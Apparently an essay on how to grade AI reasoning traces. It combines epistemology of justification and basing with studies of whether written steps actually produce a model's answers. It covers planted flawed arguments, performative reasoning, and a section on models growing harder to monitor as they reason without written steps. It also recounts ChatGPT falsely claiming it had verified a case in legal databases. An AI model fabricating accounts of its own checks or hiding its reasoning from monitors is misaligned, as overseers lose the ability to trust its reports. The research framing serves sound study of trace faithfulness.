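The survey also found that, on commonsense questions, a grader's performance on groundedness was only weakly correlated with its performance on validity. A model built to compare pairs of sentences did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models on validity. Performance on validity and coherence was much more closely correlated. It is therefore safer to check separately whether a model has the evidence and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

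Lawrence and Maasch propose a different definition of validity. A step is valid if the reasoner reaches it by exactly applying one of its current rules to its current beliefs and evidence. The rule can be a law of logic, a statistical formula or something the system has learned. This definition handles uncertain reasoning well, since an agent that correctly applies Bayes' rule reasons validly even if its conclusion is biased. Separating rules from beliefs also helps with Carroll's tortoise, who turns a rule into one more premise.

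But their definition deliberately leaves the choice of rule open, and they note that a system could pick its rules at random and still reason validly. If an agent's rule is "blame the latest change", step 4 applies it perfectly. Their second standard, soundness, requires the beliefs, rules and evidence all to be true by some outside assessment, which a grader without an answer key often can't make. An internalist standard falls between validity and soundness, since it requires good reasons for using the rule but doesn't require the rule's premises to be true.

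### A medical checklist

*FaithMed* comes close to an evidentialist grader in practice. Its developers worked with clinicians to turn the principles of evidence-based medicine into a 26-item checklist, then cut it to 15 by merging, rewriting and removing items that overlapped, rarely applied or nearly always got the same mark. A language model marks each item as met or unmet based on the step and the passages the medical model has just retrieved, so it doesn't need the right answer.

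One item checks every claim that cites a passage. The passage must support the claim, the claim must preserve the direction of any cause or association, and no inferential step between them may be missing. Another item requires the model to state whether the evidence applies to this patient.

The developers trained small models to search medical sources, rewarding both right answers and steps that met the relevant items. The table gives the checklist scores of a 4-billion-parameter model, out of 100, before and after training:

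| Part of the checklist | What a step should do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | State the clinical question precisely | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Acquire | Search for the specific fact that is missing | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| Appraise | Report sources accurately and note conflicts and gaps | 26.1 | 48.5 |
| Apply | Connect the evidence to this patient and to the options | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Assess | Admit uncertainty, recheck early guesses, weigh tradeoffs | 9.0 | 19.1 |

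One question concerned a 12-year-old with leprosy and four numb patches of skin. The untrained model chose the three-drug adult treatment for the form with many lesions. The trained model cited a passage that puts the dividing line at six lesions and chose the two-drug treatment for the milder form.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the training helped than the rise in checklist scores, which is unsurprising in a model trained on the checklist. Across seven medical benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 61.2% of questions correctly, compared with 56.5% when the developers rewarded only final answers. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.8% and 41.0%. Crediting individual steps mattered, because the larger model reached only 56.8% when the checklist reward applied to the whole trace.

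All the runs that used the checklist as a reward also rewarded right answers, so they don't show how well the checklist would work where nobody has the answers. The developers also warn that models may learn to satisfy the items without giving up unsupported claims. Some items reward displays that an internalist has no reason to require. One requires the model to visibly consider a tempting wrong hypothesis and then abandon it, so a model that reasons well from the start fails that item.

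### An instruction for graders

A grader who accepts internalism could work from these instructions:

1. List what the model had when it wrote the step: the prompt, its tool outputs and any earlier steps that passed. Add background knowledge only if you can confirm it. Leave out anything that you know and the model did not.
2. Treat another model's output as testimony, and give it only as much weight as the model had reason to give it.
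3. Decide what all this evidence together supports: belief, disbelief or suspended judgment, and with how much confidence.
4. If a competent reader couldn't see why the evidence supports the claim, require the step to give a reason, and judge that reason yourself.
5. Pass the step if it claims no more than the evidence supports. Otherwise fail it, and write down the strongest claim that would have passed. Ignore whether the conclusion is true and whether it helps to reach the answer.

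In step 3, the 5% rise in file size could explain the failures only if the job was already close to its memory limit. The agent has no evidence either way, so the evidence makes growth an unlikely cause without ruling it out. By dropping the guess, the agent treats growth only as unlikely, so the step passes. It would fail if the agent concluded that the file's growth cannot be the cause.

In step 4, the agent knows that the upgrade and the failures date from the same day, and that one other explanation is unlikely. How much this supports the conclusion depends on what else changed on 2 June, which the agent hasn't checked. An internalist would therefore pass "the upgrade is the leading suspect" but fail "the upgrade is the cause". The agent is at fault for writing as if it had checked, not for failing to check. The step would also fail on a 55% success rate for claims based on timing alone,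 but the agent can learn from the internalist grade that it should next look for other changes made that day.

In step 5, the agent has no evidence about memory use per row, so the fitting attitude is suspended judgment. Perhaps the model learned in training that the new version of the library keeps a second copy of every row. A mentalist might count that as evidence, and a grader could confirm it in the release notes. But the agent doesn't state this reason in the step, and no reader could guess it, so the step fails. The strongest claim that would have passed is that the upgrade may have increased memory use per row.

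## Whether the written reasons produced the conclusion

A trace can contain good evidence for a claim even if the model reached the claim some other way. Goldman used a similar human case to argue that justification depends on what causes a belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Arthur justifiably believes two things from which a third follows logically. He soon comes to believe the third, but only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified, even though a list of his beliefs would read as a valid argument.

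Arthur's belief lacks basing because he doesn't hold it for the good reasons he has. Most philosophers think a belief needs basing to be justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Reliabilists require basing because they grade the process that led to the belief, and Feldman and Conee require it for an attitude to be well-founded.

### What makes a reason the basis of a belief

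On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. A belief can therefore be based on a reason that the person acquired after forming the belief.

A belief can help cause another without being a reason for it, as an example from Alvin Plantinga shows. He suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't a reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and find it hard to say in general what makes a chain deviant. The same could happen with an AI agent. Its check of the input file might use up so much of its word limit that the agent breaks off and blames whatever it read last, in which case the check caused the conclusion without being a reason for it.

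Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. A reason is a direct cause of a belief if changing the reason, while holding the other causes fixed, would change the belief. This excludes the Sylvia case, but it also means that a belief isn't based on reasons further back in a chain of inferences. The advice in step 6 of the data-job trace would be based on the claim that the upgrade is the cause, but not on the log entries behind that claim, even though it depends on them. John Turri instead requires that the causal link display one of the person's habits of thought, such as reasoning by modus ponens.

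Other philosophers think that the person must regard the reason as a reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes the doxastic account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person thinks it is a good reason for that belief. Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer supports this view. A card reading convinces the lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it and sees that the argument is correct, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to keep him believing. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed, because it seems wrong to call the belief justified if the lawyer holds it only because of the cards.

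Another problem for the doxastic account is the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. The account then implies that his belief about the weather rests on his belief in God, which is absurd. For the same reason, training a model to write "the evidence above supports this" after every claim can't make the claims based on that evidence.

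Ru Ye combines the two approaches in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. On this theory, the reason must cause the belief, and do so because the person believes the reason supports it. Plantinga doesn't think seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg, so the theory correctly implies that his belief about his leg isn't based on seeing her.

Bondy mentions two further accounts. On the first, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On the second, a belief rests on the reasons the person would give for it if asked. The second would be the easiest for a grader to apply, but Arthur could satisfy it by reciting his two premises.

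### What a reader of the text can judge

A grader who reads only the trace can judge whether it contains good reasons for the conclusion (propositional justification), but not whether the conclusion rests on them. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that leaves people with true beliefs and adequate reasons for them, but makes each belief rest on a bad reason instead. The victims may not notice, because they can be wrong about their own reasons. A statement in a trace such as "I conclude this because the dates match" could also be wrong about why the conclusion was reached.

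*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. Its evidence is that models sometimes act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. The first pattern suggests that the explanation didn't produce the action. The second is weaker evidence, since a mechanic can have excellent grounds for a diagnosis and still botch the repair. Neither pattern shows whether the explanation produces the action when both are correct.

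There is also reason to expect written steps to have some effect on the conclusion, because a language model takes its own earlier text as input whenever it writes the next word. Researchers can test for this effect by altering the text or the model's internal activity, which they could hardly do with Arthur.

### Planting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted flawed arguments at the start of twelve open models' reasoning and let the models continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote one argument for each of 7,186 problems, in subjects from code to law. Each argument was plausible but had a subtle flaw that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers counted only the cases where the argument contradicted the position the model had taken without it.

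To pass, a model had to keep the same position from its reasoning through to its answer, or identify what was wrong when it changed position. It had to do this both with and without the planted argument. Adding that argument also had to change the position taken in either the model's reasoning or its answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. They averaged 24% on code and 28% on mathematics. Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the planted argument. In a "silent correction", for example, the model gives the right answer without identifying the mistake in the reasoning above it. The answer can't be based on that reasoning, because the reasoning leads to a different answer.

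However, the 49.7% isn't the share of answers that lack a proper basis. A good reasoner should openly identify the flaw and return to its original answer, but a model that does this also fails under the published formula, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. The planted argument also came from another model, so the test doesn't directly show whether the tested models rely on reasons they wrote themselves.

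### Changing the text and changing the activations

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested steps that the model had written itself. The prompt listed facts about things with made-up names, and the model had to link two to six of these facts, writing down each intermediate name. For example, a problem might ask for the neighbor of the keeper of Dorvin.

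The researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that one step would produce a different name, and worked out which final answer would follow. As the model solved the changed problem, they recorded its activations where it wrote the new name. They then reran the original problem and substituted these activations at the matching place, leaving the original name in the written text. If the model gave the answer predicted for the changed problem, they counted its answer as depending on that step.

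By this test, the answer depended on 76.9% of the steps written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Substituting the activations at a random place produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Even substituting the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt produced it only 83% of the time, so some of the apparent failures probably come from the method. For this model and task, at least, the written steps mostly lead to the answer.

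The usual, simpler test is to edit the name in the text and let the model continue from there. On the same problems, this changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time. There were 111 steps that passed only the editing test and 14 that passed only the activation test. The gap between the tests' pass rates was 20 percentage points on two-step problems and 7 on six-step problems, perhaps because the model can do more of a short problem without relying on the written steps.

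Editing a step probably overstates how much the model relied on it, because the model may follow the new text even if it never used the old one. Marshall Swain's theory of basing faces a similar difficulty. It counts a reason as a basis for a belief if the reason caused the belief, or would have caused it in the absence of the actual cause. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. If she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore counts the period as a basis for her belief about the length, even though she holds that belief because she measured it.

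The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its load-bearing share fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. All these figures come from runs in which the model answered correctly and in the required format, which the smaller model did on only 120 of 250 problems. The problems were artificial lookups in which each step supplies a name that the next one needs, and that kind of dependence isn't guaranteed in a debugging trace.

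### Answers that settle early

A model may also settle on its answer long before that answer appears in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, the researchers converted the model's internal state into probabilities for possible next words. They treated the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether it had appeared in the text yet.

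The internal signal and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches the researchers detected, 58.0% were steps where the signal had already stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. On one set of planning problems, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 98.3% of questions correctly, but its signal and text agreed at only about a third of steps.

An early commitment doesn't prove that the later text has no effect, so Li and colleagues also altered the text. Replacing the steps written after the signal had settled changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace off at one of these late steps also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Both results are what we would expect if the model had already done the necessary work by then.

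The 30% threshold is low enough that a model split evenly between two answers would count as committed, but thresholds from 10% to 50% gave similar results. The method also requires an answer key. Without one, a grader would have to track the model's own final answer instead.

Reading the text more carefully is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues had three language models judge the traces, and the judges largely agreed with one another. But the judges described 82% of the inspected cases as the model settling early, whereas the internal readings indicated that it had kept writing after the answer had settled. So agreement among graders who see only the text is weak evidence that they are right about what produced it.

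Saying that a model has "settled on" an answer doesn't require saying that it has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using notions broader than belief and desire that would apply even to a thermostat that represents the temperature. He proposes "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A grader could use such a log to see when the model settled on a claim, but would still need an experiment to find out why.

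### What each kind of interference shows

| What the researcher does | If the conclusion changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a step | The model needed the step, or the gap disrupted it | The step did no work, or another reason was enough without it |
| Edits a step | The model follows the new text | The model had the information from elsewhere, or ignored the edit |
| Plants someone else's argument | Text in the trace can lead the model to a conclusion | The model ignored the argument, or saw through it |
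| Substitutes activations from a changed problem | If the predicted answer appears, the step carried that content | The step did no work, or the content took another route |

A model can also have two reasons that are each sufficient for the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table that could stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the center. If a researcher deletes one reason and the conclusion stays, the model may still have relied on both. To check for this, the researcher can delete each reason separately and then both together.

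### Problems solved without visible reasoning

These experiments all used open models with at most about 120 billion parameters, and the strongest models can do much more without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

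A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a wider range of tasks, found that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

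The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that reasoning without written steps improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes to its architecture.

A model that can solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes. Of the two small Qwen models, the more capable one relied more on its written steps. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, a right answer is some evidence that the written steps mattered. As models solve harder problems without writing, this evidence covers fewer problems, and for the others a grader has to test directly whether the model based its answer on the written steps.

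### Grading an argument and grading a reasoner

One could reply that this doesn't matter, because a proof is good regardless of who wrote it or why. If Arthur wrote down his two premises and the conclusion, a reader justified in believing the premises could check that the conclusion follows and believe it on that basis. The reader's belief would then be justified, even though Arthur's is not.

This reply is right when the purpose is to decide whether to accept a result, because the grader is then judging the argument itself, and how the argument was produced doesn't matter. For example, someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can check the proof without asking how a model found it.

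The reply needs a qualification for arguments that fall short of proof. A valid argument stays valid whatever information is added, so it doesn't matter what information the writer of a proof left out, but new information can weaken an argument from evidence. A model that settles on a diagnosis first may then report only the facts that fit it. A reader can safely accept the diagnosis only after checking that the trace includes the important evidence for and against it.

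The reply fails when the purpose is to predict how the model will do on new problems, because the grader is then grading a reasoner. Suppose upgrades cause 80% of job failures at one company and 20% at another. An agent that always blames the latest upgrade will be right 80% of the time at the first company and 20% at the second. It can write much the same argument at both, whenever an upgrade happened at about the right time. A grader who read only its arguments at the first company would have no warning that it would do badly at the second.

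The reply also fails when developers use the grades for training, because a reward strengthens whatever produced the text. If the model settled on the upgrade out of habit and then composed good reasons, rewarding the trace reinforces both the habit and the skill of composing reasons. Li and colleagues warn that process reward models may reward a model for continuing to write fluently after it has settled on its answer.

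Han and colleagues found signs of such an effect when they compared versions of the same model. Models trained on worked examples passed their test less often when training also included reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers and proper format. The pass rate fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They also scored outputs with an existing reward for reasoning steps. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher than consistent ones (0.67 versus 0.63), so this reward would not correct the problem.

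### If the model had settled on the upgrade first

Suppose the model in the data-job example had settled on the upgrade before it wrote step 2. The text would be the same, so the argument would get the same grade. It would still support the upgrade only as the leading suspect.

The grade for the reasoner depends on why the model settled on its conclusion. It may have already read the date of the upgrade and been convinced immediately by the match with the first failure. Its conclusion then rests on the reason in step 4, which it merely wrote down late. Or it may blame the latest upgrade whenever a job fails. In that case the date did not influence its conclusion, and even the modest claim that the upgrade is the leading suspect lacks a proper basis. A reliabilist would want to know how often that habit gives the right answer, and an internalist who requires a conclusion to be based on the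 stated reason would fail the step.

Step 3, where the agent finds that the file has barely grown, came too late to produce the conclusion. It could still help sustain the conclusion if the agent would have dropped the upgrade on finding that the file had doubled in size.

A grader can test both possibilities by changing what the agent finds and running it again from the start. In one version the failures begin on 20 May, well before the upgrade, and in another the file has doubled. This test needs neither an answer key nor access to the model's activations, and it avoids the main problem with editing because the model writes the whole trace itself. The grader should run each version several times, since the same model can write different traces from the same prompt.

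If the agent blames the upgrade in nine of ten runs with the original dates and in eight of ten with the failures moved earlier, the matching date probably has little to do with its conclusion. The step then belongs with the agent's other claims that blame the latest upgrade regardless of the dates. The 55% success rate for claims based on timing no longer applies, and the grader has to measure the rate for this other group.

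## Cases where reliability and reasons disagree

Reliable reasoning usually comes with good reasons, so a reliabilist and an internalist will give most steps the same grade. Philosophers have tested both theories on cases where someone reasons reliably without having good reasons, or the reverse, and a grader could find a similar step in a trace for each case.

### A clairvoyant and an unexplained hunch

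In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the US president is in New York. No image or feeling comes with the belief, and he has no other information about where the president is. Simple reliabilism holds that a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, so it counts Norman's belief as justified.

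BonJour thought this was clearly wrong. As Beddor recounts the argument, Norman either believes that he is clairvoyant or doesn't. If he does, he has no reason for that belief, so he can't rationally rely on it. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows he has no way of finding out where the president is, and he should drop his belief about the president's location as an unfounded hunch.

Suppose an AI agent sees only a list of recent changes and writes "The upgrade is the cause", with no explanation. Engineers have compared 500 of its earlier hunches with the causes they eventually found, and 490 (98%) were right, but nobody has told the agent this. A reliabilist would easily pass the step, since even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy is about 96%. An internalist would fail it because nothing available to the agent supports the claim.

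One reliabilist reply is that Norman does have evidence against his power. Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed his odd convictions turning out true by now. Beddor supports this with the case of a clairvoyant baby who believes, through his power, that his father is in the kitchen. The baby hasn't had time to collect evidence either way, and Beddor is inclined to call his belief justified. A language model is more like the adult Norman, because its training text contains plenty of evidence that people who guess at causes are often wrong.

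Other critics reject BonJour's standard. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that the standard relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Wallis objects in *Internalism and Irrationality* that we can't easily separate a person's own perspective from the psychological processes that produce their beliefs.

The agent's hunch might also come from sound reasoning that it never wrote down. Lyons discusses a similar case in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*. Sarah knows that Sacagawea joined the Lewis and Clark expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby in August 1805. Most of us could work out that the baby was born in February, so Sacagawea was pregnant when she joined. Sarah reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning, but entirely unconsciously, because of brain surgery she doesn't know about. Lyons thinks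 her belief is unjustified because she has no beliefs about when the baby was born or how long a pregnancy lasts. If he is right, sound hidden reasoning isn't enough to justify a model's claim. But the secret surgery may explain much of our reaction to Sarah, and Lyons allows that some thinkers could simply "see" the answer.

The grader is in a better position than Norman and Sarah, whatever we decide about them. Someone who had checked 500 of Norman's hunches would have excellent evidence for believing the next one. Likewise, a grader who knows the agent's record can justifiably believe that the upgrade is the cause, and an evidentialist should agree that this belief is justified. BonJour's objection applies only to the agent's own claim, and developers could answer it by putting the record in the agent's prompt.

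Asking an agent for its reasons afterwards is a poor way to find out how it reached a claim. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, describes a lawyer who in 2023 asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, although it had invented the case and had no access to those databases. Newer models are far more capable, but the reason a model gives on request still may not be the one that produced its claim.

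### Trusting a well-tested black box

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people can be justified in believing the output of an algorithm whose workings they can't follow. Many philosophers and computer scientists instead ask for transparency, which means showing how the algorithm got from its input to its output. Durán's view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which takes more than a good track record.

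Nobody can observe this tendency directly, so Durán looks for three types of "reliability indicators": the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and its acceptance by a competent community. He compares an algorithm to a microscope, which we trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, researchers know enough to interpret what they see through it, and other scientists can accept or reject their observations.

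The agent's correct answers on 490 of the 500 failures indicate that it performs well, which is a good reason to rely on its hunches. A grader could also check how the engineers chose the failures and whether anyone else confirmed the causes.

Durán applies the theory to a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photos. They used more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and the network was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorized the photos. Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies believing that a person is a criminal. He argues that facial traits alone can't justify such a belief, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data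 and adjusting the settings.

Reliability alone does not easily support this verdict. The network gave true outputs most of the time when tested, but Durán rejects it largely because of what we know about faces and crime. That knowledge is a reason to doubt the output, so he seems to rely on the kind of evidence that internalists ask for. His definition also has Norman's problem, because it counts a user who has never heard of the indicators as justified as long as the algorithm is reliable. If the user has to know about the indicators, the justification comes at least partly from the user's evidence about the algorithm.

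A reliabilist can explain part of what is wrong with the network by looking at which cases the developers counted. About 40% of the photos showed people convicted of or wanted for crimes. Suppose someone uses the network on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals, and it is right about 95% of each group. It will flag 95 criminals and 495 other people, so only 16% of those it flags will be criminals. The 98% rate for the agent's hunches likewise holds only for failures like the 500 that the engineers checked. If the company starts to have different kinds of failure, the grader can't tell from a bare hunch that the rate no longer applies, but could at least check a stated reason.

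### A deceived thinker and forged records

Internalists' favorite case is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen published in 1984. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary, but a demon causes all the perceptual experiences people have in her world. When she seems to pick up her coffee cup, there is no cup. Her perceptual beliefs are nearly all false, so simple reliabilism counts them as unjustified. But she has the same experiences as someone in an ordinary world and responds to them equally well, and many people judge that her beliefs are justified.

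Suppose an AI agent audits a company by comparing invoices with delivery records. It finds that they match and concludes in its reasoning trace that the goods arrived, but a manager has forged both sets of documents. The manager has forged most of the company's records, so the agent's method is unreliable there. A single forgery wouldn't be a problem for reliabilism, since a reliable process can produce an occasional false belief.

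Reliabilists can reply that we should measure the reliability of Renée's perception in a world other than her own. On indexical reliabilism, which Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña developed, calling her belief justified can mean either that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in our actual world, which is true, or that it is reliable in hers, which is false. Beddor raises the difficulty that the demon could apply the same rule to us, and measured by the demon's world, our perceptual beliefs are unjustified. Defenders can answer that we measure by our own world when we call a belief justified, and that we have no clear intuitions about what would be correct to say in the demon's.

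The forging company is part of the actual world, so a grader needs a more local version of this reply. Suppose the agent's audits are right 96% of the time at ordinary companies and 10% of the time at this one. The 96% better measures how well the agent reasons, though anyone deciding whether to pay the invoices should consider the 10%. If developers trained the agent on the lower figure, it might learn to distrust genuine records too.

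A related reply is to measure a process's reliability in its normal conditions. On one account, these are the conditions in which the process can perform its function. Human vision exists because it represented our ancestors' surroundings accurately, so this is its function, and Renée's demon prevents hers from performing it. But if Renée's ancestors had always lived under the demon, their vision would never have represented anything accurately. It would then lack this function and have no normal conditions.

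AI agents largely avoid this difficulty because designers can give them a function, as they do with a fuel gauge. But for the same reason, the normal-conditions reply doesn't help with unexplained hunches. Keith Lehrer imagined Truetemp, a man whose surgeon secretly implants a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. The device works as designed, so the reply implies that his beliefs are justified, even though he has no idea why he has them.

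Some philosophers accept that Renée's beliefs are unjustified but say she is blameless for holding them. Similarly, someone who drives at 61 mph in a 60 mph zone because a broken speedometer reads 59 has broken the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor objects that when it seems to Renée that she is sipping coffee, it would be odd to advise her to believe that she isn't, or to suspend judgment, so she seems to be believing as she should. The reply also assumes that people confuse being justified with being blameless, and Beddor questions whether there is independent evidence that they do.

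Lyons has suggested giving Renée credit for her inferences, many of which would lead to true conclusions if her perceptual beliefs were true. In the audit, though, the problem is the inference itself. The agent correctly reports that a delivery record lists 40 crates, then wrongly infers that 40 crates arrived. Even the local grade for that inference should therefore be low if the grader measures reliability by conditions at this company.

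### A reliable step that ignores contrary evidence

New information can also make a reliably formed belief unjustified. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture in good light and believes that it is red. A museum employee then tells her that it is a white sculpture under hidden red lights. The employee is mistaken, but Dina has no way of knowing this, and her belief is no longer justified. Her eyesight is as reliable as ever, so simple reliabilism seems to imply that her belief is still justified.

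Suppose the log in the data-job example also has a line recording that the job ran out of memory on 1 June, the night before the upgrade. The agent reads the line, doesn't mention it, and still concludes in step 4 that the upgrade is the cause. If claims based on matching dates are right 80% of the time and the threshold is 80%, step 4 still passes when the grader groups it with those claims.

An internalist would regrade it. In the earlier calculation, where the upgrade's date matched the first failure, the odds that the upgrade was the cause were 30 to 9, or 77%. Suppose the job runs out of memory for some unrelated reason on one night in a hundred. If the upgrade is the cause, the failure on 1 June was unrelated and had a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If something else has caused the failures since 1 June, that failure was expected, but the upgrade had only a 1 in 30 chance of coming the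 day after it. The odds that the upgrade is the cause are now 1/9 × (1/100)/(1/30), or 0.3 to 9, which is about 3%. The internalist would now fail even the claim that "the upgrade is the leading suspect", although the upgrade is in fact to blame.

A reliabilist could say that the agent's process has changed from "blaming a change because the dates match" to "blaming a change while ignoring an earlier failure", which is unreliable. Loughrist (2021), in *Defeaters and the generality problem*, argues that defeat is therefore a special case of the generality problem, the problem of choosing which type of process to measure. We already treat seeing in a blizzard and seeing in clear weather as different processes, and he thinks any rule that handles such cases will also handle defeaters. Beddor is less sure, because most people would say simply that Dina *saw* that the sculpture was red, and ignoring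 a warning may not affect the process type if only a belief's causes determine it.

A grader can test whether the distinction matters by comparing the hunches' accuracy when the log contradicts them with their accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose the log contradicted the agent's hunch in 20 of the 500 failures that the engineers checked, and 8 of the agent's 10 errors were among those 20. The hunches were then right in only 12 of those 20 cases, or 60%, but in 478 of the other 480. The 98% average would greatly overstate the reliability of a hunch that conflicts with the evidence.

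In Goldman's original theory, a belief is defeated if the believer had another reliable process available and would have given up the belief if they had also used it. Available processes include recalling old evidence and working out what it implies, but not gathering new evidence. Dina had such a process available, because she could have believed the employee. The agent could have compared the date of the first failure with the date of the upgrade and would then have dropped its claim, so step 4 fails.

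This account gives the wrong result when something defeats the defeater. Suppose the log also notes that an engineer had capped the job's memory on 1 June for a test, and that the job finished normally an hour later without the cap. The failure that night no longer counts against the upgrade, and the odds return to 30 to 9. But comparing the two dates is still a reliable process available to the agent, and by itself it would still have made the agent drop its claim. Goldman's account therefore seems to imply that the claim is still defeated.

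The account also counts too many things as defeaters. Beddor imagines Harry, who sees a tree in good light. Harry is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a skeptic in 1975, would have advised, and he would follow that advice. If he had made the prediction, he would have suspended judgment about the tree, so the account implies that his belief is defeated. We could count only processes that the believer *should* have used, but Goldman wanted to explain justification without terms like "should".

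On Beddor's own proposal, a person has a reason for a belief when some reliable process available to them would lead from their current state to that belief. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false, or that the person's grounds for it don't indicate that it is true. Harry's prediction about Unger is neither kind of reason. Beddor borrows a procedure from John Pollock to handle defeaters that are themselves defeated. Every reason counts at the start. In each later round, a reason counts unless another reason that counted in the previous round defeats it.

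In the data-job log, the 1 June failure defeats the matching date, and the engineer's note defeats the failure. Only the note counts in the first round after the start. In the next round, the matching date counts again because the failure didn't count in the round before. Nothing changes after that, so the date supports the upgrade again, but only as strongly as it did before.

### Matching steps to a list

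Most people who call Norman's belief unjustified haven't worked through a theory of defeat. Goldman later proposed approved-list reliabilism to explain how they reach that judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people first learn which ways of forming beliefs are reliable in the actual world and remember them as lists of good and bad processes. They then judge a belief by checking which listed process matches or strongly resembles the one that formed it. Norman's clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which is on most people's bad list, so they call his belief unjustified even when told that his clairvoyance is reliable. Renée uses vision, which is on the good list.

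Grading with a rubric works much the same way. A rubric for debugging might list running a test before naming a cause as good and relying on timing alone as bad. The grader matches each step to an item, which is quick and doesn't require knowing the right answer. But if the rubric has no item about contrary evidence, the grader won't catch an agent that ignores the failure on 1 June.

The approach has a more basic problem with methods on neither list. Few people have any view about devices like Truetemp's implant. Suppose an agent finds faults by comparing a job's memory graph with thousands of graphs from past failures and choosing the closest match. This resembles both consulting earlier cases, which is good, and judging by appearances, which is bad. The verdict then depends on which resemblance the grader happens to notice. A rubric should therefore let graders mark a method as unlisted,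 so that someone can test it on problems with known answers and add it to the right list.

Approved-list reliabilism is also a theory of how people judge justification, and their lists can be wrong. In some versions, two people with different lists can disagree about whether a belief is justified and both be right. A team of graders can't accept conflicting grades for the same step, so it needs a shared list backed by measured success rates.

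### Requiring both support and reliability

Several philosophers have combined reliabilism with evidentialism. In Comesaña's version, a belief is justified if and only if:

1. The person has some evidence, and
2. The person bases the belief on that evidence, and either
   - the evidence includes no beliefs, and forming this belief on that evidence is reliable in the actual world, or
   - the evidence includes beliefs, all of them justified, and forming this belief on that evidence is conditionally reliable in the actual world.

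Norman's belief fails the first clause because he has no evidence. Renée's passes because the second clause measures reliability in the actual world. But the theory doesn't handle defeat, because a person can base a belief on only part of their evidence. For example, Dina can base her belief on how the sculpture looks and ignore what the employee said.

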